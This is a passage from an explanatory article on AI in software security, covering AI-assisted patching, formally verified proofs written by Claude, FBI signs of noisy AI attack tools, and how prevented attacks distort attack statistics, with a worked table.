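Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws and write fixes, which probably explains much of the record number of fixes in the summer of 2026. The Record reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers decades of accumulated flaws.

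A fix protects only those who install it, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The owners of the firewalls in Dream's report depended on the manufacturer to update PHP, because it was part of the product.

AI can also help show that a program is free of a certain kind of flaw. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying one operating system kernel took experts 20 person-years.

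A proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than a record without attacks. By the rule of three, a million failed attempts allow a success rate of up to three in a million. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, including those nobody has tried, but only for the property that somebody chose to prove. One of the new proofs shows that certain programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A similar proof for the booking program would not rule out the clinic flaw if the program hands over the records without a memory error.

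Dave Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. According to Martin, Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another victim, but a clinic that lets an agent change its booking system in the middle of the day may lose its appointments.

The attack tools are currently easy to notice, which gives defenders one advantage. The FBI lists signs such as sudden bursts of traffic, accounts created within seconds and, in some cases, the word "artex" in the name a program sends when it contacts a server. Because the attacks also move quickly, the bureau recommends systems that cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected computers without waiting for a person to review the case.

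Noisy tools also distort the statistics. If defenders detect 60 per cent of attacks made with a noisy tool but only 20 per cent of those made by hand, then 100 attacks made with the tool instead of by hand will raise the number detected from 20 to 60, with no increase in attacks. If later tools are as quiet as a careful person, the count could fall while attacks increase. The FBI already warns that attackers may change the names their programs identify themselves by, which would remove the easiest clue.

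### Repairs that leave no attacks to count

If a defender repairs a flaw before anyone attacks it, the record of attacks looks the same as if the flaw had never been dangerous. Suppose 1,000 small programs each have a flaw that attackers could exploit. Before AI, nobody repairs them, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked in a given year. AI then raises the chance for an unrepaired program to 20 per cent, but also helps the makers of 950 programs find and repair their flaws first.

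| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with the flaw still open | 1,000 | 50 |
| Yearly chance of an attack on each | 1% | 20% |
| Expected attacks per year | 10 | 10 |

The risk has risen twentyfold for the 50 programs without a repair, although somebody who looked only at the last row would conclude that AI had made no difference. The national total is steady only because other people made repairs, so it should not reassure the manager if the booking program is one of the 50.

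The manager would learn more by comparing repaired systems with similar unrepaired ones. Owners rarely leave a system unrepaired just to make that comparison, but researchers do this with decoys. In the PHP case, the 35 break-ins on Karimi's unrepaired servers are some of the best evidence that the fixes mattered, although those servers were easier to attack than most.
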